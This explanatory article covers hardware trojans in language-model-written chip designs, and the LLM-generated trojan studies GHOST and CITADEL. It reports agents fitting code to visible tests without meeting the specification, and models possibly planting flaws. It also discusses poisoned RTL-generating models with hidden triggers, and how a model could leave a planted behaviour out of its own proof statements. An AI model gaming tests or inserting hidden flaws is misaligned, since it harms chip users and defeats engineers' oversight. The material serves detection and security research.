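# Hidden flaws in chip designs written by language models: how they are tested for and what the tests show

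## How a chip design is written and where a hidden flaw can sit

A digital chip is a network of logic gates and small memory elements on a piece of silicon. The largest hold billions of transistors, so engineers describe what the circuit should do in a hardware description language, chiefly Verilog or VHDL, instead of drawing the network by hand. Software translates that text into gates and then into a layout that a factory can make. Since 2023 some of the text has come from large language models. Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security*, date the first finished chip design produced with such a model to that year. They count 21 research papers applying these and related models to hardware design and security in 2023, 86 in 2024 and about 250 in 2025.

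A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden, malicious change to a circuit. Researchers first studied trojans inserted by people, such as dishonest suppliers, insiders or factory staff. They now also have language models write trojans to test detectors, and some ask what could happen if the model that writes a company's ordinary code is untrustworthy. Both lines of work assume a fair amount about how a specification becomes a chip and who can change the design along the way.

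### From specification to silicon

Architects start by writing a specification, mostly in prose, of what the chip must do, how fast it must do it, and how much power it may use. Colleagues review the specification, and some teams build a rough simulation of the whole system in an ordinary programming language such as C. Later checks compare the design with the specification, so behaviour that the specification leaves out usually has no dedicated test.

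Design engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) code. It describes the circuit as registers, which hold values, and the logic that moves data between them on each tick of a clock. Most chips also include ready-made blocks from other firms, called third-party IP (intellectual property), which the engineers connect to their own code. Verification engineers check the result with testbenches, code that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks its outputs. For some requirements they use formal tools, which try to prove a statement about the circuit for every possible input.

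Next, a synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The program also optimises the circuit by removing logic it finds redundant and choosing from the gates the factory offers. Engineers check the netlist against the RTL by simulating both, or by equivalence checking, which compares two versions of a circuit mathematically. These comparisons catch translation mistakes, but they miss a trojan that was already in the RTL because it is in both versions.

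Physical design turns the netlist into a layout. Engineers, either in-house or at a contractor, run programs that divide up the area of the chip, place each gate and route the wires. They check that every signal arrives before the next clock tick and that the layout obeys the factory's manufacturing rules. Neither check covers what a gate is for, so a malicious gate that meets the timing and manufacturing requirements will pass both.

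Tape-out is the release of the finished layout for manufacture. The factory, or foundry, makes the chips, and someone packages and tests them. From this point nobody can edit the circuit, and a correction means another round of manufacture, a "respin". (Field-programmable chips, whose logic the owner loads after manufacture, are the exception.)

Unintentional design errors often reach manufactured chips. In Siemens EDA's industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first silicon was a success, down from 14.4% in 2024, and errors in logic and function remained a major cause of respins. The survey had 604 participants overall, and verification took roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's executive summary. The survey does not establish why the success rate fell. Because accidental errors are so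 common, a team that finds something odd in its RTL has good reason to suspect an accident before a trojan.

### What a few lines of Verilog describe

The module below is a harmless two-bit counter, adapted from an example in *Mapping to cell libraries*, part of YosysHQ's documentation for the synthesis program Yosys.

```verilog
module tick_counter (
  input  wire       clock,
  input  wire       clear,
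  input  wire       run,
  output reg  [1:0] value
);
  always @(posedge clock)
    if (clear)
      value <= 2'd0;
    else if (run)
      value <= value + 2'd1;
endmodule
```

On each rising edge of the clock, the counter goes to zero if `clear` is on. Otherwise, it goes up by one if `run` is on, returning to zero after three.

This code is closer to a wiring diagram than to a list of instructions for a processor to carry out in order, which is how somebody who knows C or Python will read it. The plus sign becomes an adder, a physical group of gates. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* explains, for a similar fragment, that the adder computes its sum all the time, whether or not the clock is ticking. On the clock edge, the register just copies in the value at its input, and every other register on the same clock does so at the same moment. In the primer's example, the two statements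 `a <= b; b <= a;` therefore exchange the contents of two registers. In most programming languages, the equivalent assignments would leave both variables with the same value.

Synthesis turns the counter into two flip-flops (one-bit memory cells, one for each bit of `value`) and a few gates. In YosysHQ's example, the program can use only five kinds of cell: a buffer, an inverter, two simple gates (NAND and NOR), and a flip-flop. The flip-flop has an area of 18 units, more than four times that of a NAND.

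This parallelism makes it easier to hide a flaw. Extra lines in a program usually take extra time to run, but extra lines of RTL become gates that work in parallel with the others on every clock tick. The chip runs as fast as before unless the added gates lengthen the slowest path between two registers.

### Trojans, bugs, weaknesses and debug features

*Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) defines trojans as deliberate modifications that create unwanted functions outside the specification, and notes that they can enter at the RTL, in the netlist or at the foundry. Most have two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the usually rare condition that activates the trojan, together with the gates that detect that condition. The payload is what the trojan then does, which may be to leak a secret, grant a privilege, slow the chip down or even damage it.

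A trigger may activate on one combination of values on a set of wires, or on a sequence of values over consecutive clock ticks. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) says that nearly all published triggers build on these two types. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) points out that the chip behaves like a clean one until the trigger activates. The same paper calls the trigger optional. Trojans without one are always on, and they have to work through side effects such as power consumption because routine tests would catch a permanently wrong output.

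Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, discuss a standard example of a trojan with a rare trigger. It comes from Trust-Hub, the public collection of mostly hand-made trojans that many researchers use to test their detectors. The trojan sits in an encryption circuit and leaks the key when one particular 128-bit input arrives. A random input triggers it with probability 1/2^128, so at a billion random inputs per second, the expected wait is around 10^22 years.

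An honest bug is also a departure from the specification, but an unintended one. A security weakness is any flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not someone put it there deliberately. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of these weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), whose hardware entries include faulty access control and insecure state machines. A circuit can pass all its tests and still contain a security weakness, as *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) points out for RTL written by language models. A debug feature can do the same thing as a payload. For example, many chips have a port through which engineers can read internal registers. The manufacturer put it there on purpose, and it is legitimate because the documentation discloses it to customers and explains how to lock it.

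The definition of a trojan depends on what the author intended and disclosed, neither of which is in the circuit. For example, a block that guards an encryption key might use two bits to select one of three specified modes: idle, encrypt, and a factory test in which engineers can read the key. Two bits can take four values, and in the RTL the unused fourth value leads to the same branch as the factory test. An engineer might write this innocently because it saves a few gates and no legal command ever produces the fourth value, but a saboteur might write it because he knows another way to produce that value. The code and gates are identical in both cases, so no measurement of the chip will reveal which of them wrote it.

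Hu and colleagues say much the same in general terms. They draw no strict line between a trojan and a design flaw that tests hardly ever reach, except that the trojan is malicious and the flaw is accidental, and they say their detection method works equally well on both. They also describe trojans hidden in behaviour that the specification leaves undefined, like the fourth mode value here. Engineers mostly verify that a design does what the specification requires, and a design with such a trojan still does.

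The author's intent hardly affects whether this chip is safe to manufacture, since the fourth value needs fixing either way, but it is almost all that matters in deciding whether to accept more code from that author. A detector that examines the circuit can directly help only with judging whether the chip is safe.

A flaw's structure sometimes gives indirect evidence of intent. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write trojans whose payloads imitate entries in MITRE's catalogue, so that they look like known kinds of mistake. But each trojan must also have a rare trigger, which needs gates that compare signals with some arbitrary pattern. A comparison that corresponds to nothing in the specification is hard to explain innocently, although leftover test code can look similar. The mode example is the harder case because it has no such comparison.

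### Who the attacker might be

Every trojan study assumes that someone in the chain is dishonest and the others are honest. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) describes three standard versions of this assumption. An outside supplier may sell a block that already contains a trojan. Someone at the integrator, the firm that assembles the whole chip, may add one during design, with access to every part. Or the foundry may depart from the design during manufacture. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks* adds a contract designer and a compromised design tool as possible sources in the design phase.

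A supplier or an insider can edit the design's source code, while a foundry receives a finished layout. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains that a foundry has to find empty space on the chip for any extra gates and then route wires to them. Checks on the source code cannot catch gates added at this stage.

Whether the defender has a clean version of the design to compare against depends on who the attacker is. Thangellamudi and colleagues trust the original designer and the foundry but not the integrator, who may alter the RTL before synthesis, so the designer still has a clean version. If the supplier is dishonest, no clean version ever existed. Hu and colleagues name this lack of a trusted original as one of the main difficulties with purchased blocks.

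### When the author is a language model

A model that writes RTL from a specification is in the same position as a supplier of third-party blocks, because its user receives new code and has no clean version to compare it with. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) draws this parallel and counts even the company that provides the model among the possible adversaries. It also gives two reasons why a chip firm might download a small model that somebody else has fine-tuned (trained further on specialised examples), even though the firm cannot verify what went into it. Sending secret designs to a cloud service may breach confidentiality, and good training data for hardware is scarce.

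Researchers worry about poisoning, in which someone slips examples of malicious RTL into the fine-tuning data, each tied to some feature of the request. The resulting model scores normally on benchmarks but writes malicious or degraded code when a request has that feature. "Trigger" can therefore mean either the feature of the request that sets off the model or the condition on the chip that sets off the circuit. One attack can involve both, perhaps years apart, and the person who types the request is the victim. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which proposes a defence for such models, warns that malicious circuitry can survive functional verification and be costly or impossible to remedy after fabrication.

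Hidden flaws can also arise without poisoning. A user can tell a model to insert a trojan, which is how most researchers get their test cases. In principle, a model might also plant flaws because of goals it picked up in training that no person chose. Rezakhani and colleagues do not model that possibility, but the user would still have plausible code and could not assume that the model wrote it in good faith.

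*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents that carry out chip design steps on their own, divides the trust problem into random errors and malice. Telling the two apart in a human author's work means guessing at intent. Intent is an awkward word to apply to a model, but a tester doesn't need it. They can run the same request a thousand times, vary the wording, and see whether a flaw appears at random or under particular conditions. This makes the distinction easier to test than it is with a human author, but only if the tester has some idea which conditions to vary.

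### Why researchers run these tests on RTL

RTL is text, so one model can write it and another can review it without anyone manufacturing a chip. YosysHQ distributes its synthesis program free and open-source, and free simulators are also available. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes an open course in which students practise inserting trojans in online notebooks. Because experimenters plant the flaws themselves, they can check whether a detector's result is correct.

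The less obvious attraction of chip designs is that tools can prove how some of them behave. A synthesis tool accepts a loop only if it can unroll it completely, and a circuit cannot request more memory as it runs, as a program can. Every design that becomes a circuit therefore has a fixed number of register bits and a finite number of states. The counter above has four states and, besides the clock, two one-bit inputs, which makes sixteen cases. A formal tool can check them all and prove, for instance, that `clear` always leads to zero. Few ordinary programs can be checked this completely. But each extra register bit doubles the number of possible states, so the tools may run out of time or memory on large designs before they reach an answer.

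A proof also covers only the statements that someone wrote down. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* proposes that a model should deliver such statements together with its RTL, so that engineers could rely on a machine-checkable proof instead of trusting the model. That would help against random errors but much less against deliberate flaws, because a model that sent the fourth mode value to the factory test could leave that value out of its statements, and the proof would still go through. Model-written checks therefore must be tested too. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* runs each check, unchanged, on a design known to be correct and on four altered copies, and counts every scheduled attempt, including those in which the model produced nothing usable.

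## What language models write in chip design, and how often it is wrong without intent

According to Ghimire and colleagues, the first chips designed with a language model needed a lot of human intervention because the models could not carry a design to tape-out without errors. By 2026, several groups had agents that wrote whole processors. These agents are models that run in a loop with ordinary design tools, where they edit the RTL, simulate it, read the result and edit again. The code still contains unintended mistakes, and anyone looking for sabotage in it needs to know how common those mistakes are and what they look like.

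### A processor from 219 words

An agent built by the company Verkor designed VerCore, a small 32-bit processor. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave the agent a 219-word requirements document, the manuals for the open RISC-V instruction set, a compiler toolchain and Spike, a program that simulates RISC-V processors. In a reported 12 hours, the agent produced several versions of the processor and took them to a layout file. The best version reached 1.48 GHz, short of the required 1.6 GHz. Verkor compares its speed to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

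VerCore exists only in simulation and as a layout made with ASAP7, an academic kit that models a 7-nanometre process. All the figures are Verkor's own, although the company promised to release the RTL and scripts so that others could repeat the work.

The agent began with a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote each module together with a testbench, joined the modules, and ran test programs on both VerCore and Spike to compare their register values and memory accesses. One log includes an ordinary mistake in an early version of VerCore. After a jump, a processor has to discard the instructions it has already fetched from the old path. VerCore did not, so one of those instructions ran and wrote to the wrong register. The comparison with Spike revealed the error at the test program's third register write, and the agent traced the cause in the recorded signals.

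Other problems were harder to detect with tests. When the requirements document set no limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. It was still a correct RISC-V processor, so its slowness would count as a fault only if someone had thought to require speed. The models also sometimes misread Verilog as a list of steps, as described in the previous section, and in one case the agent tried to speed up the circuit by reducing the number of dependent lines of code. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects remain critical.

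Two months later, the same team reported larger designs in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The largest, which took about 80 hours, is an accelerator for running language models and has more than 5,000 floating-point units. Its outputs differed slightly from those of the reference software. Most of the differences were acceptable rounding, but any of them could have been a bug, so the agent had to trace each one. There was at least one bug, an approximation formula whose error was too large for some inputs. A subtle planted error in such a design would have been among many harmless discrepancies.

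The agent also wrote an encryption core and checked it with standard test cases and about 100,000 random inputs. This is a sensible way to test for accidental mistakes, but it would almost certainly miss a trigger like the one in the Trust-Hub example. Krishna and colleagues say human review is the major bottleneck, because the agent can produce designs faster than people can read them.

### An honest fault that looks like a trojan

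Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, ran their processor on an FPGA. A human set the goals and approved the work, while agents wrote and checked the RTL. The design began as a very simple core and became one that handles up to three instructions per clock cycle and can execute them out of order.

One intermediate candidate had a new branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which way the program will go next. In a short test of ten iterations of the CoreMark benchmark, it needed fewer clock cycles than the previous version. Over 8,000 iterations, it needed 9.98% more. Simulation showed that the candidate was slightly faster until iteration 238, then about 10% slower for the rest of the run. The cause was in another predictor, which decides how long a read from memory should wait for earlier writes. A certain stored value made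 the read wait every time, which prevented the event that would have corrected the value.

The record contains no sign that anyone intended this flaw, and the agents diagnosed and repaired it once the long run had exposed it. A reviewer who saw only the RTL could suspect a trojan, because the circuit behaves well in short tests, then reaches an unusual internal state and slows the chip down from then on. The innocent explanation is convincing because the record includes the earlier versions, the test results and the reasons for each change, none of which a reviewer could recover from the RTL alone.

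### What the companies claim and who measured it

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market for chip-design software, and all three now offer agents. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collected their claims and traced who had measured each one. All the speed figures come from the vendors or their customers, and the baselines differ.

| Company | Claimed gain | What it refers to | Who measured it |
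|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One round of RTL validation, from five weeks to under a day | Not stated; a deployment at Nvidia |
| Altera, a Cadence customer | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | Altera, in Cadence's release |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Time to validated RTL, against its own flow without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 times in select cases | Specification to verified RTL, against a team effort of four to six months | Synopsys |
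| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL | Fujitsu, in Synopsys's release |
| Siemens | More than 10 times faster | Characterising a library of circuit cells, which is not RTL work | Siemens |

The claims are about speed and effort, so they are weak evidence of how often the RTL is wrong. Synopsys's claim of 20% more test coverage, from the same comparison as its 50-fold speed-up, comes closest to measuring quality. Fujitsu's figure of 10% to 30% is far below 50-fold, though the two figures describe different work.

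Humans still approve the important steps. Cadence announced "Level 5" autonomy in June 2026, but one of its directors told Tom's Hardware that this applied to one domain and that most of the company's agents were at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys says human engineers must always be in the loop, and one of its executives said the crucial approval checkpoints are human-driven. Between those checkpoints, the agent proposes a change and an established simulator or formal tool checks it.

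Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* compares claims made by chip firms. OpenAI says that AI helped with the implementation, verification and arithmetic circuits of its Jalapeño chip, which went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI reports that one multiplier improved by 56% over a human baseline and one accumulator by 10%. Humans remained responsible for the architecture. Going by the article, OpenAI has not published what share of the RTL its models wrote.

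In late August 2026, Architect Labs went further and claimed AI had designed almost all of its Redwood accelerator. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its system then generated and verified the RTL and wrote the firmware, all in under two weeks. Redwood runs on a field-programmable chip and has not been taped out. The claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over an Nvidia product assumes a manufactured version that does not exist.

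### How a benchmark scores RTL

Researchers measure how often a model writes correct RTL by giving it many specifications and putting each answer through a series of checks. In *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), a tool first checks that the code is valid. The design must then pass a testbench and, for some tasks, a formal check of a few properties. Finally, it must synthesise and meet its timing target. A design that fails any check scores zero, however small or fast it is.

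Many published scores depend mainly on the testbench. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single submission. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five submissions passes. On the same benchmark, the model in *RTL-Interact* (2026) scores 48.7% on pass@1 and 68.9% on pass@5.

That benchmark is NVIDIA's CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems), with 783 problems written by people. The tasks include writing a module, debugging one and writing tests for it. Older benchmarks are smaller and easier. VerilogEval v2 has 156 problems, mostly based on exercises from a teaching website, and RTLLM v2 has 50.

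The test conditions can matter as much as the model. When Bhadra limited models to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer, GPT-5 solved 28 of 60 tasks and returned no usable code on 22. Eight days later, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it solved 43, one more than Claude Opus 4.8. The two runs also differed in smaller ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gain. Knechtel and colleagues describe a study in which changing only the sampling settings moved the same model's pass rate by up to 25.5 percentage points.

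### Scores in late 2026

In *BEHAVE*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) tested recent models as agents in September. Each model could run design tools and revise its work for up to 60 turns. The researchers then checked the final RTL against a hidden reference model. The fourth benchmark in the table is BEHAVE-Eval, their own set of 60 harder tasks. The last column comes from *Kolpona* (2026), whose baseline is one of the same models without tools.

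| RTL pass@1 (%) | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 73.1 |
| RTLLM v2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 66.0 |
| CVDP, specification to RTL | 95.7 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 37.2 |
| BEHAVE-Eval | 85.0 | 88.3 | 55.0 | Not tested |

The columns for Qwen3.8-27B are not a clean comparison, because Wu and colleagues used a different checker and first repaired inconsistencies in the older benchmarks' specifications. Still, most of the gap probably comes from letting the model test and correct its own code. The strongest agents fail few of the older tasks, but even they get roughly one in eight of the BEHAVE-Eval tasks wrong. (The difference between 85.0% and 88.3% is two tasks.)

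Newer models still often make RTL errors on some kinds of task. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), an agent must rebuild a circuit after experimenting with its pins. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 lead by a wide margin, but across all the models tested, only 12.0% of attempts produced a fully working circuit, or 14.8% when the agent also received guidance about the circuit's function. This task is reverse engineering, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table.

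Agents are also worse at building tests than at passing them. The strongest agent in *DVBench* (2026) fully succeeded on 21.05% of 95 tasks that required a complete verification environment, including a reference model and a working testbench. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra passed 99.4% of VerilogEval, but the testbenches it wrote for itself exercised only 71.0% of the lines of its RTL on average. An engineer who accepts a design because the agent's own tests passed may be accepting code that those tests never ran.

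Language models have been tested less on VHDL, the other main hardware language. According to *VHDL-REPOBENCH* (2026), a new collection of about 100 open-source VHDL projects, most benchmarks cover Verilog, although VHDL remains widely used in industry, including in safety-critical systems. *VHDLSuite* (2026) offers 206 VHDL problems, all converted from VerilogEval and RTLLM. Verilog scores should not be assumed to hold for VHDL, because results can vary widely between languages. In one study reviewed by Knechtel and colleagues, models attempted the same 202 tasks in six hardware languages, and pass rates ranged from 83–88% for Verilog down to 3–10% for a version of C.

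### Faults that a passing score hides

A benchmark can miss errors because its tests are weak. Bhadra planted 775 small faults, one at a time, in the reference designs of RTLLM and ran the benchmark's own testbenches on them. The testbenches caught 56.8% of the faults, and two passed designs in which a main output was inverted. Among the third of designs with the most places for a fault, the median testbench caught 61.4%. Some of the faults may not have changed the circuit's behaviour, in which case the true detection rate is somewhat higher. Bhadra is an independent researcher working alone, and 14 of the 60 testbenches in his own suite also fell short of his 95% standard, but others can check his public logs.

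Tests can also reject good designs. One of RTLLM's reference designs, a divider, fails its own testbench. A testbench that compares outputs on every clock tick will also reject a correct circuit that takes a tick longer than the reference, even if the specification allows the delay. A benchmark's failure rate is therefore only a rough estimate of the rate of unintentional faults, and may be too high or too low.

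An agent that sees the test results can also fit its code to the tests. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, ran GPT-5.3 in a loop on several benchmarks, including nine categories of CVDP. The agent passed 23.9% of the CVDP problems after the first iteration and eventually passed all of them, though one category took 82 iterations. It could read the simulator's messages and failure reports throughout, and the same tests decided the final score. Yu and colleagues warn that some solutions may match the visible tests without implementing the specification, and that existing benchmarks cannot detect this.

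Such code would be correct on every tested input and wrong on others. A trojan shows the same pattern, but here the agent would only have been trying to pass the tests. Neither "accident" nor "sabotage" describes this well, and reviewers can expect to find it wherever an agent has written code to pass a fixed set of tests.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. Knechtel and colleagues report that one study found contamination rates near 100% for VerilogEval in most commercial models. Translating the problems into VHDL may not help much, since a model that remembers the Verilog answer could translate it. Verkor's critics raised a similar objection to VerCore, because open RISC-V cores are easy to find online. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious and say they know of no earlier hardware that implements the algorithm in their larger accelerator.

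NVIDIA withholds CVDP's reference solutions to make memorisation harder. This also stopped Bhadra from auditing CVDP's testbenches, because his method needs a correct design to plant faults in. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether those tests are better than RTLLM's.

### Security weaknesses that nobody requested

A circuit can pass its tests and still contain a security weakness, so the pass rates above don't measure how often models write such weaknesses unintentionally. A model that scores 99% could write them more often than one that scores 60%.

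To measure how often language models write insecure designs without intent, researchers can request ordinary blocks without mentioning security, check every answer for known kinds of weakness, and divide the number of flawed answers by the number of requests. The checking is the hard part. Knechtel and colleagues describe a checker, VeriCWEty, that looks for weaknesses listed in MITRE's catalogue. Its precision is 89%, so about one in nine of its alarms is false, but precision does not measure how many weaknesses it missed. Its training labels came from a majority vote among language models, so a rate based on its alarms would partly reflect those models' criteria for insecure code.

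The experimenter must also decide what counts as unrequested. One of the designs in *Design Conductor 2.0* is a network switch that adds up numbers from several senders. People instructed the agent not to bother clearing old values from the buffers after use, because new data would overwrite them. This is harmless if every buffer is overwritten before anyone reads it, but otherwise it could leak data. An auditor who saw only the RTL might blame the model for leaving old data behind, even though it had followed its instructions.

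### What finding a flaw says about intent

Suppose that one module in a thousand comes from a saboteur, whether a person or a model, and that the saboteur's modules always contain a certain kind of flaw. Suppose also that honest modules contain the same kind of flaw 15% of the time, which is GPT-5.6 Terra's failure rate on BEHAVE-Eval. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sabotage once a reviewer finds the flaw is

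0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.15) ≈ 0.7%.

The discovery makes sabotage almost seven times as likely, but sabotage remains very unlikely. If honest modules contained this kind of flaw only once in 100,000, the same calculation would put the probability of sabotage at 99%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the comparison shows that the result depends most on how often honest authors make this particular mistake. An overall failure rate is a poor substitute because it combines errors as different as a miscounted clock tick and a comparison against an unexplained 128-bit constant.

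A saboteur who wants a flaw to look accidental will choose a common mistake. Thangellamudi and colleagues' trojans do this in part, by imitating catalogued weaknesses. Poor performance can also look accidental. Knechtel and colleagues describe a poisoned model that writes a slow adder instead of a fast one when given a certain keyword. Verkor's agent, with no known poisoning, also wrote slow hardware when nobody had specified the speed. A reviewer who finds a slow adder can fix it straight away, but to learn whether it was deliberate, they would have to test the model with and without the suspected keyword.

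## Studies in which language models inserted trojans on request

To test a trojan detector, researchers need designs that contain trojans and clean designs to compare them with. Krieg notes in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (2023) that nobody had reported a real hardware trojan attack as of that year, so the whole field works from assumptions about what one would look like. Since researchers can't collect real examples, they make their own by adding a trojan to a copy of a clean design.

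A bad test case can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If a trojan doesn't work, missing it shouldn't count against the detector. A detector that finds a trojan with its own conspicuous port may still miss one that is better hidden.

### What Krieg found in Trust-Hub

Krieg examined 83 of the 106 infected designs in Trust-Hub, a collection that researchers had relied on for over a decade. He graded each design yes or no on four properties. *Correctness* means that both the host design and the trojan meet their specifications. *Maliciousness* means that the trojan harms the secrecy, integrity or availability of the system, and that an attacker could set it off. *Stealthiness* means that the ordinary design and verification steps don't reveal the trojan. *Persistence* means that the trojan still exists after synthesis. Krieg called a design effective only if it had all four properties,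 and three of the 83 did.

Krieg graded more than 40% of the designs as failing on persistence. This can happen because simulators and synthesis programs may interpret badly written code differently. In an encryption circuit he uses as an example, the trojan waited for its trigger in simulation, as intended, but after synthesis the trigger signal came on as soon as the circuit left its reset state. The trigger code produces latches, memory cells that can change whenever an enabling signal is on, while the rest of the circuit uses flip-flops, which change only on the clock edge. The trojan also sent the stolen data out through an extra output port. If the engineer who installed the block didn't connect that port, the synthesis program might remove the whole trojan as unused logic.

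Krieg also found other kinds of defects. Most of the trojans supplied as netlists had triggers that a program had inserted automatically. When he used a solver to look for inputs that would activate them, he almost never found any. In one group of serial-port designs, the clean original could not send data. All 28 of the trojans in AES encryption circuits came with extra files, modules or ports that a buyer could easily notice.

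The count of three out of 83 is strict, because a single failure disqualifies a design and Krieg treats even mixed tabs and spaces as a possible giveaway. More than a third of the designs failed on correctness alone. Some of these contain serial-port trojans that work and stay hidden, although the host design is faulty. They could still be useful for a detector that examines only the structure of the added logic. The problem is worse for a detector that examines the netlist after synthesis, because synthesis removes some of the trojans it should find. A detection rate on Trust-Hub therefore means little unless one knows which designs were tested and at which stage the detector examined them.

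Krieg recommended repairing the existing collection of test cases or documenting its limits, while other researchers wanted new test cases. Earlier programs could insert trojans automatically, but they used fixed templates, needed a person to configure them, or had to learn from examples first. A general-purpose language model can read a design it has never seen and return an altered version in seconds.

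### GHOST: 27 attempts, 14 valid trojans

In *Unleashing GHOST*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) asked three models to insert trojans into three designs: a memory controller of 52 lines, a serial port of 430 lines and an AES encryption core of 768 lines. For each design, they asked for a trojan that corrupts results, one that leaks data and one that stops the circuit from working. Each model made one attempt at each of the nine combinations, for 27 attempts in all.

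A valid trojan had to pass four checks in order. A compiler had to accept the code. The design then had to pass its original testbench, which shows that it still behaves normally while the trojan is inactive. Next, the trojan had to activate in a testbench that the researchers wrote for it by hand. Finally, the researchers synthesised the design and repeated the simulation on the resulting gates to see whether the trojan had survived.

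| Check | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Keeps normal behaviour | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Activates when triggered | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Survives synthesis | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Valid overall | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Each check applies only to the designs that passed the one before, so a high percentage in a late row can hide a poor overall result. The three models did equally well at writing code that compiles, but four of Llama 3's nine attempts failed the third check because the trojans did not work. One problem was trigger conditions that no input could satisfy.

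Nine attempts per model are too few to rank the models precisely. If GPT-4 and Gemini were equally able, chance would produce a gap as wide as eight successes to five about 30% of the time. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 is much harder to attribute to chance. The length of the design made no visible difference, as five of nine attempts succeeded on the longest design and the same number on the shortest.

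The journal version, *Unleashing GHOST* (2025), adds a repeat test, which shows that results vary between attempts at the same request. In the original run, Llama 3's only valid trojan disabled the memory controller. The researchers then asked Llama 3 for the same kind of trojan ten times with each of three wordings. The most successful wording produced two valid trojans, and the other two produced none. In a preliminary set of ten attempts with a minimal request, five corrupted data instead of disabling the controller. In at least one of those five, the model's code comments still described the trojan as the kind requested. A test set labeled from the model's descriptions would contain such errors.

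### How well hidden the 14 were

Some of the 14 valid trojans were crude. In the example that Faruque and colleagues print, GPT-4 gave the encryption core a new input that turns the trojan on and a new output that delivers the key. Anyone who compared the core's connections with its data sheet would see both. Another of GPT-4's trojans enlarged the memory controller by 41%, from 10,964 cells to 15,429. That was the largest percentage increase, and ten of the 14 trojans added less than 2%. The percentage depends heavily on the size of the original design. A trojan of 75 cells made the small serial port 23% bigger, while one of 375 cells made the encryption core only 0.22% bigger.

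Twelve of the 14 also contained names that a simple text search for suspicious words would find. According to the journal version, the researchers had kept such names to make the experiment easier to follow and replaced them afterwards.

An appendix to the journal version estimates how likely each trojan is to activate by accident in normal use. Three activate within 10 milliseconds, including the trojan that enlarged the memory controller by 41%. They presumably passed the check for normal behaviour because the original testbenches stopped too early. Another three have estimated activation chances of 0.4% to 6% on random data, high enough for ordinary use to set them off quickly. Four more can't activate by accident, but only because they depend on an added input pin, a visible change of the kind that Krieg's stealthiness test forbids.

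That leaves four trojans that have no trigger pin and a negligible estimated chance of activating by accident. Gemini wrote three of them and GPT-4 wrote one. GPT-4 clearly leads on the four checks, but it would come second under a rule closer to Krieg's definition of stealthiness. These counts are very small, and even these four trojans may activate by accident more often than estimated, because the estimates assume random data and the traffic in a real chip is repetitive. Still, whether a model counts as good at writing trojans depends on which properties the experimenter requires.

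Faruque and colleagues announced in 2024 that the trojans were publicly available, but according to the journal version, the infected designs are now available only to verified researchers who ask for them. The university's research compliance office advised this restriction. It is a reasonable precaution with malicious designs, but it slows independent regrading of the kind Krieg did for Trust-Hub.

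### CITADEL: 15 out of 15

Thangellamudi and colleagues had the highest success rate with their CITADEL trojans, which imitate catalogued weaknesses. In results reported in October 2026, they used GPT-5 to make three trojans for each of five designs: two memory designs, an AES encryption core, a small processor and a small system-on-chip with several peripherals. All 15 trojans compiled, survived synthesis and worked when a hand-made testbench activated them. None activated in simulations with up to 100,000 random inputs, which is a small fraction of the inputs such circuits can receive.

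The framework forbids new ports and new modules, so the trojan has to fit into existing logic. This avoids two of the faults that Krieg found in Trust-Hub and makes the test cases more realistic than the GHOST trojans that have their own trigger pins.

In CITADEL, GPT-5 ranks the weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue by how well they might fit the design, but a person chooses which weakness to use and which signal the trojan should attack. GPT-5 then rewrites only the module that contains this signal. In GHOST, the model had to find a place for the trojan itself. CITADEL's 15 successes show that GPT-5 can write a trojan at a place a person has chosen, but they are weaker evidence that it can find a good place.

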